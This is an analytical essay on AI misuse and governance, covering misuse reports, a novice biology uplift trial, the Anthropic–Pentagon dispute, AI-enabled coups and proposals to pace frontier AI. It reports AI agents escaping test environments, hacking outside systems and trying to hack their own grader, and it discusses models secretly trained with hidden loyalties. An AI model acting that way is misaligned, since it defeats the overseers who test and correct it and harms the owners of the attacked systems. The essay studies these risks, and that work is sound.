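The table applies this to two kinds of attack, assuming that each able person makes one attempt a year. All the numbers are invented.

| | Fraud or extortion | Mass killing |
|---|---|---|
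| People with access to a capable model | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Willing to attack | 1 in 1,000 (1 million people) | 1 in 10 million (100 people) |
| Able, among the willing | 1 in 100 (10,000 people) | 1 in 1,000 (0.1 people) |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Successful attacks per year | 1,000 | 0.001 (one in 1,000 years) |
| If AI makes ten times as many people able | 10,000 | 0.01 (one in 100 years) |
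| If AI makes 100 times as many people able | 100,000 | 0.1 (one in 10 years) |

The chance of at least one successful mass killing within ten years rises from about 1 per cent at the original rate to 63 per cent in the bottom row, even though people are no more malicious.

AI mainly increases the share of would-be attackers who are able to attack, because a model can supply knowledge that used to take years of training. Amodei, quoted in Axios, argues that most lone attackers are disturbed and unskilled, and that such people could benefit most from AI that makes mass killing easier. He thinks biological attacks probably won't start as soon as they become widely possible, but he sees a serious risk that over a few years, among millions of people, someone will carry out an attack with casualties in the millions.

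A model that spots an attacker's mistakes may raise the chance that the attack succeeds, though defenders using the same model may lower it. Cheap, obedient help may also make a few more people willing to do harm, just as more participants were willing to cheat when Köbis and colleagues let them leave the cheating to a machine.

A single developer can give everybody access to a dangerous AI model, even if every other developer withholds it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any member of a group can take an action alone, the member most optimistic about its effects decides whether it happens. Suppose ten developers could each publish a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own computers. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each developer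 has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe and going ahead. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

The weights can reach someone who wants to do harm even if none of the ten does. As a remedy, the paper proposes that each member take the others' judgment into account before acting, even when they feel sure. But a cautious group can also be wrong and keep a useful technology from people who need it.

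### What developers have caught

The best evidence about real misuse comes from the companies that make the models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Several of the attackers wanted money. One criminal group broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The group then collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another attacker sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from a single victim. The same attacker then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying but failing to reach an unreleased Claude model.

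Other attackers had political aims. A French-speaking activist attacked 42 targets connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The activist then combined the stolen records with older leaks to build a search engine that named people linked to a political movement. Anthropic considers this one of its clearest examples of AI helping one person attack the privacy of many people.

States used the models for espionage. A Russian-speaking group, which Anthropic links to Russian state intelligence, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) had described a Chinese state-sponsored operation as a fundamental shift. By September 2026, less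 than a year later, Anthropic was finding the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated.

AI-written propaganda has achieved less. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, adjusting their politics to suit each client. Hardly any real readers responded. Of the nine influence operations Anthropic described, those with the widest real audience belonged to people who already had a radio or television station.

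OpenAI has also caught covert campaigns. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used fake personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer's content criticising the United States. The people behind the accounts used ChatGPT to write posts and to do routine work, such as writing code to log in to several social media platforms automatically.

AI can write the text for an influence campaign, but people still have to find an audience. In August OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign that promoted a supposed expert institute based in Israel. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, notes that the campaign relied on a credible-looking organisation and a steady supply of content, and used no dramatic deepfakes.

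These reports are incomplete, and no outsider can tell by how much. A developer sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different models at different stages, so an attacker refused by one company may just go to another. For example, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, but OpenAI could not see what the user asked other models to do. Developers also have no record of what people do with models they run themselves from published weights.

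A developer also cannot report the attackers it failed to notice, who may be the most skilled. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable ones and not typical, so nobody can calculate from them how common misuse is. The company also has commercial interests in the subject. One of the report's seven categories of harm is distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, which copies a rival's product and is a different kind of harm from spying on dissidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that the report names two Chinese competitors, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

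### Is this only ordinary crime made cheaper?

A sceptic could accept all of these cases and conclude that AI has only made ordinary crime easier. Anthropic's own findings support much of this view. None of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique, and most exploited familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and outdated software. AI reduced the labour the attackers needed. In some of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

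Cheaper crime can do great damage without coming close to a catastrophe. Even 100,000 frauds a year, as in the first column of the table, would not make society collapse. Criminals also strike often, so banks and software companies can learn from each wave of attacks and improve their defences.

But we can learn little about the second column from the record of ordinary crime. Suppose that two years ago AI raised the rate of successful mass killings from one every 1,000 years to one every ten. There would still be an 82 per cent chance that none had happened since, so the absence of such an attack is weak evidence that AI has not increased the danger.

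The criminal cases show that AI can do the work of skilled people in some kinds of attack. Hacking suits AI because the work consists of text and code, and an agent gets feedback within seconds on whether an attempt has worked. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to work with their hands and might wait weeks to discover a mistake.

### Can a beginner with a chatbot do laboratory biology?

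*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with this kind of work. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety filters were off, so their refusals do not explain the result.

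The main test was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI made no statistically significant difference to the core tasks together or to any single task. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

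If AI multiplied the number of people willing and able to carry out a mass killing by 1.4, the invented rate in the table would rise from one in 1,000 years to about one in 700, far less than the hundredfold increase in the bottom row. Participants in the trial also didn't have to obtain a laboratory and materials, as a real attacker would. But a determined attacker could spend much longer than eight weeks and work with other people.

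AI helps beginners much more with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. The one exception was a set of long written questions on virology, where novices with and without AI scored about the same. Good answers from an AI evidently do not give a beginner the manual skill to carry out an experiment or the experience to see why it failed.

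Developers have since judged newer models to be more dangerous. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's lower danger threshold, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026). In November it decided that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns help with new kinds of weapon. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

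These judgments are compatible with the trial, which used models more than a year older. A developer that cannot rule out a danger may also reasonably act as if it exists. But nobody has published a trial of the same size with the models of late 2026, so the size of the change is unknown. Some people do ask AI for this kind of help. WDBO, an American broadcaster, reports that Anthropic's September cases included a request to help make a virus more harmful.

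### The Pentagon's demand

Large states already have trained scientists and soldiers, so AI adds less to their ability to do harm. It may have more effect on what they can do cheaply, such as watching everyone at once, and on whose agreement they need. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought publicly over this.

According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which relies mostly on undisputed facts, American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill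 without a human decision.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to trust with killing, and that lawmakers had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what a government could do with its data. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

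Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He also threatened to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".

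The government penalised Anthropic the next day. Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

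The government had a serious case. Hegseth argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights, and that a company had no right to a veto. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that the Pentagon considered Anthropic's two limits unnecessary because law and military policy already covered them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that the department would depend on a "black box" from a hostile supplier. He said Anthropic had suggested that officials call it in real time if they needed an exception, which would work badly in the middle of a battle. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer spoke in court of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

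Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected most of this on 27 August. She ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind, and the evidence showed that Anthropic could not change or switch off a model once the military had it. Lin also noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. She wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier, but that the wider penalties were illegal.

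A federal appeals court in Washington then sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case about a designation under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the judges split 2–1 on 25 September. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

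Lin's ruling remained in effect, so the result was mixed. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. The Pentagon did not wait for the case to end, and in September Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that it was about to finish replacing Claude in its classified work.

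The dispute is not evidence that American officials planned to spy on the public or build weapons that kill on their own. They demanded permission for any lawful use, and a military can have good reasons to dislike a supplier's conditions. But Anthropic's refusal took very little capability away from the state. The two limits existed only in a contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor technically enforce the limits. Its rivals OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the department could use their models instead.

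### A coup that needs fewer people

Surveillance and autonomous weapons could also help a leader stay in power illegally. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or warn somebody. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that if AI systems could do these people's work, a small group, or even one person, might no longer need their cooperation to seize power.

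If a plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. If AI reduces the number to 20, the chance rises to 82 per cent. Real people influence one another, so a popular leader might keep 1,000 followers quiet much more easily than this calculation implies, and fear can silence many people at once, but large conspiracies are still harder to hide than small ones.

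Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could give a small group this kind of power. The head of a state or company could openly deploy AI that obeys only them. Someone could secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone, and the hidden loyalty might spread as that model helped to build its successors. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking, which is easier to imagine when developers use their models internally.

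In one of Anthropic's cases, AI did work, on a very small scale, that might trouble a human employee. A Russian-speaking operator at a radio station in the Central African Republic asked Claude to write staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also had Claude score employees' articles and recommend whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out the political bias in the scoring, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued. But Claude refused to label real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. A model that refuses illegal orders can therefore obstruct a coup, like a conscientious official, unless the plotters can retrain it.

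There are good reasons to doubt that anyone could carry out such a coup soon. Robots cannot yet replace an army or police a city. Rivals may have comparable AI, and creating a secret loyalty would require skilled people, any of whom could reveal it. No government has fallen this way, so the concern rests on reasoning about what future systems might do. But each task that an army or ministry hands over to AI reduces the number of people who could refuse an order, even when the only aim is to save money.

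The people best placed to build such a loyalty into a model work for the companies that train it. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei called it "somewhat awkward" for someone in his job to say that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", after authoritarian governments. Axios reports that he pointed to these companies' control of large data centres and the most capable models, and to the influence some could have over tens or hundreds of millions of users every day. He wrote that they could even use their products to brainwash those users. His warning applies to Anthropic as much as to its competitors, and even if a company has good intentions today, whoever controls its models later would not have to follow them.

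## Who can stop a dangerous decision, and what would change the incentives?

To stop a company's dangerous decision, an outsider has to find out about it in time and have the power to block it. Finding out is hard because the company knows far more about its product than anyone else. If a model behaves strangely in an internal test, the only people who know may be employees whose bonuses depend on launching the model.

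Regulators without their own experts often rely on experts from the company they regulate. They may let the company design the safety tests, although it will know which tests its product can pass. They may also let it choose and pay its inspectors, who then have a reason to please it. If a regulator is strict anyway, the company can threaten to move its work somewhere with weaker rules, and politicians who want the jobs may give in.

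### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed its checks

Most of these problems were present when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The fullest official account is *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee.

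The pressure on Boeing began in December 2010, when Airbus announced a version of its A320 that burned less fuel, and airlines ordered it in large numbers. Boeing decided in 2011 to put bigger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because a new aircraft would have taken years longer. The engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed it down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and in both crashes a false reading made MCAS force the nose down repeatedly.

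Cost affected what Boeing told the FAA. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to switch to the new version without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required it. House investigators found notes from a 2013 meeting where Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and more training. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who set training requirements, but a jury later acquitted the one prosecutors charged.

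The FAA also let Boeing do much of the checking. American law allows the agency to authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who answered said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

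Boeing had evidence of the danger years before the crashes. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The House investigators found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

The FAA could have grounded the aircraft after the first crash. It estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. China grounded its fleet the next day, and the United States followed two days later.

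Incentives explain only part of what went wrong. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that Boeing's documents never presented MCAS as one complete function. The FAA therefore assessed it in pieces, much as the seven teams at the imaginary company each approved one part of a model.

### Where aircraft and AI differ

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), by Dario Amodei, portrays politicians as slow to act. Amodei has proposed the FAA as a model for regulating AI. According to a summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), he wants outside testers to check frontier models for dangers such as help with bioweapons, and he wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. The FAA has that power over aircraft, but the 737 MAX case showed that it still depended on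 Boeing, the company it was regulating.

AI would be harder to oversee than airliners. Engineers could explain exactly what MCAS did and rewrite it, but nobody can yet do this for a large model. An airliner cannot hurt passengers while it is still being designed, but AI can do harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into other companies' systems. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX by keeping 387 aircraft at airports, but they could not recall a model once someone had stolen or published its weights. Aviation has also become safer because people learn from each crash, which would not work for AI if the first disaster killed everyone.

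AI is relatively easy to monitor because only a few companies train frontier models, and their computers record almost everything those models do. A fairly small team with full access could therefore monitor the whole industry.

### Who can order a halt?

The next table shows who can order a frontier developer to stop at each stage.

| | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company |
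| California's frontier AI law | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| EU's AI Act | No clear power | Disputed | The European Commission, within the EU |
| Company law | The board | The board | The board |

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's new name for AI, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, in training and in use, for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems. A separate internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an independent outside auditor. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

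The accord carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding", while Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The text, quoted at length in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), leaves open the option of turning the four layers into law later. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

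The accord could still do some good. In 2021 a Delaware court let Boeing's shareholders sue its directors, partly because the board apparently had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes. A director who has received an auditor's written warning cannot easily claim ignorance afterwards.

Congress has not added anything stronger. In the week of the accord, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep pushing it, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Earlier that month, the Senate had blocked John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, which a single objection can block.

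Other proposals were no closer to a vote. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley also had a safety bill, but senators told Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that none of the three bills was advancing. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled by the day of the accord. The administration's proposal would create no new regulator and would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

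For now, states have set most of the American rules on AI. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 averaged about $1 million every 11 minutes. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025 that requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

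The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their makers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that takes in $46 billion a year, four times Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, 3 per cent is about $1.4 billion. A company that expected to gain $10 billion by skipping its last safety tests, as in the earlier example, might pay the fine, but losing its European customers would be a more serious threat.

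Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law does not cover such tests because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the EU can keep a finished model off its market but cannot regulate the testing during which these incidents happened.

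### Insiders who know first

Employees are often the first to see a danger. According to Basu, the New York Times revealed on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In 2018, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory urged his superiors to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. His superiors kept the factory running, and the first crash came a few months later, although investigators blamed MCAS, not the factory.

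California's law forbids frontier developers to punish employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer on another team may have to rely on weaker general laws. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The employee still needs to reach someone with the power to act, and for decisions about training and internal use, that is usually the company's own board.

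Anthropic's governance structure protects the company from impatient investors better than it protects the public from the founders' mistakes. To make the board less dependent on shareholders, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. The trustees may not directly hold company stock, so they don't lose money if a launch is delayed. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) adds that the seven founders, through a single share, have 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

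A board can also have full legal power but be unable to use it. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Many of those employees were due to sell shares in a planned sale soon afterwards. The directors had given the public few details, so outsiders could not judge whether they were right, but any board that wants to stop a valuable project now knows that its staff may quit.

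### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei (2026) has set out a plan for adding outside checks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons for slowing down that September: AI's growing help in building its successors, and the July escape of OpenAI's agents, which had tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

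Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check the company's training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of cooperation between competitors raise legal problems.
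3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that anyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, but the other two steps were not binding on anyone. Amodei said he had opposed earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He considers today's models good subjects for study, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

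In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The next table, which draws mainly on Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026), compares them with what Anthropic already does.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a frontier model enters training or internal use | Publishes a risk report every three to six months |
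| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block training and release | Makes the final decision itself |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside staff with employee-like access | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit | A wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much stronger model may help improve later ones | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past set levels of capability unless safety has kept up | Has delayed one model and paused general releases of new frontier models |

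Parekh notes that Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Outsiders therefore cannot hold the company to the steps in the right-hand column, and Anthropic has dropped a firmer promise before.

The delay set Anthropic back by moving the start of its next model's training from November to January at the earliest. Amodei may extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough, Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Constantin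 (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's prices are weak evidence, but they suggest that a chief executive can announce a short delay without panicking investors.

### What would a waiting period do?

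A 14-day wait would delay progress by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one. A wait of W days then costs W × (1 − 1/s) days of progress:

| Speed-up from the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
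| 10 times | 12.6 days | 81 days |

The rule has little effect while AI improves slowly, but a larger effect when each model greatly speeds up the development of the next, which is when people most need extra time. It also gives testers a chance to find a flaw before the model can pass it on to its successor. Anthropic may still use the new model for safety and security research during the wait.

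Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI past the point where anyone could stop it. On that assumption, humanity would gain only 84 days even if all work stopped during each wait. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop, not just slow down. He also objects that Amodei recommends waits of 60 to 90 days for everyone but will not adopt them alone, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

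Amodei replies in both essays that stopping would forgo great benefits and let authoritarian states build the technology first. He believes careful developers can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If it is wrong, good evaluators and a short wait would do more to help people see a disaster coming than to prevent it.

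### Limits on how capable AI may become

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI companies to agree on those limits and to have safeguards ready before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They also think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and see competition as protection against concentrated power.

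OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable AI may become, while Amodei's would limit how fast it advances. A complete rule would need both limits, because companies could still race to reach a capability limit, and with only a speed limit they would eventually reach every dangerous level. It would also need a way to measure capability that developers could not easily manipulate. OpenAI's proposal does not yet bind anyone, including OpenAI.

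Many scientists want a stricter rule. In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other leading AI researchers, along with thousands of people from outside the field, signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. Companies would have to persuade scientists and the public before they began, whereas Amodei's and OpenAI's plans let them keep building unless someone finds a problem. The letter's main weakness is that it does not specify who would measure consensus or enforce a ban.

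### Who should pay the inspectors?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry police itself. He asks who would pay the embedded evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argues that an evaluator who earned a fifth as much while sitting beside the company's staff would eventually apply to join them. If the company's backers paid the evaluator a competitive salary instead, the evaluator would depend on those backers. Banks also have supervisors in their offices, but the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks Anthropic's arrangement looks more like Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

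Good experimental evidence supports part of this objection. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For about half the factories, picked at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

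AI developers could pay a fee into a similar fund, and a public agency could choose the evaluators. The White House accord instead leaves each company to find its own auditor. Evaluating a model is harder than measuring smoke, so rechecking an evaluation would need a second team of experts with the same access.

METR's record at Anthropic is better than Karpf's comparison implies. Its reviewers publicly disputed the company's view of its warning threshold, although Anthropic later withheld much of their evidence. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Amodei's November essay partly answers this objection by calling for a law that would require evaluators and let testers block training, but the objection holds until Congress passes such a law.

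Self-policing has sometimes worked when a regulator could force companies to act. American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) credits the institute with large improvements, because every company knew that another accident could ruin them all. Yet the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. The owner replaced its top executives only after the government regulator closed the plant in 1987, following reports that operators slept on duty.

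### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Karpf also charges that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the law to require. The general worry is reasonable, because large companies may welcome rules that keep small competitors out. If complying with a new law costs $50 million a year, that is about 0.1 per cent of $46 billion in revenue, but it would bankrupt a start-up with $20 million.

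Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would escape them. His speed limit would hurt the leader most, because it covers models significantly more capable than earlier ones, and followers could catch up while the leader waits. His second step is a greater danger to competition, because companies that meet to agree on a slower pace could also agree on higher prices. This is a reason to have a public agency set the pace without the companies taking part.

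Amodei uses hiring to illustrate his "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety measure, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says after a few such messages, other companies almost always become more interested in the measure. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may give whatever reason they think Anthropic wants to hear. The approach also works only for measures that job-seekers can see and care about.

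### Making developers pay for danger

Liability is the most direct remedy for the externality, and Amodei opposes weakening it. He wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and he does not want compliance with an AI law to protect them from lawsuits. He also thinks liability alone is not enough, and Mowshowitz agrees. The limit Shavell identified still applies, since a court cannot collect more than a company owns.

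The 737 MAX case shows how liability can miss the people who make the decisions. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle the criminal case. The fine was $243.6 million of that, and most of the rest compensated airlines. When Boeing's directors settled with shareholders for $237.5 million, their insurers paid.

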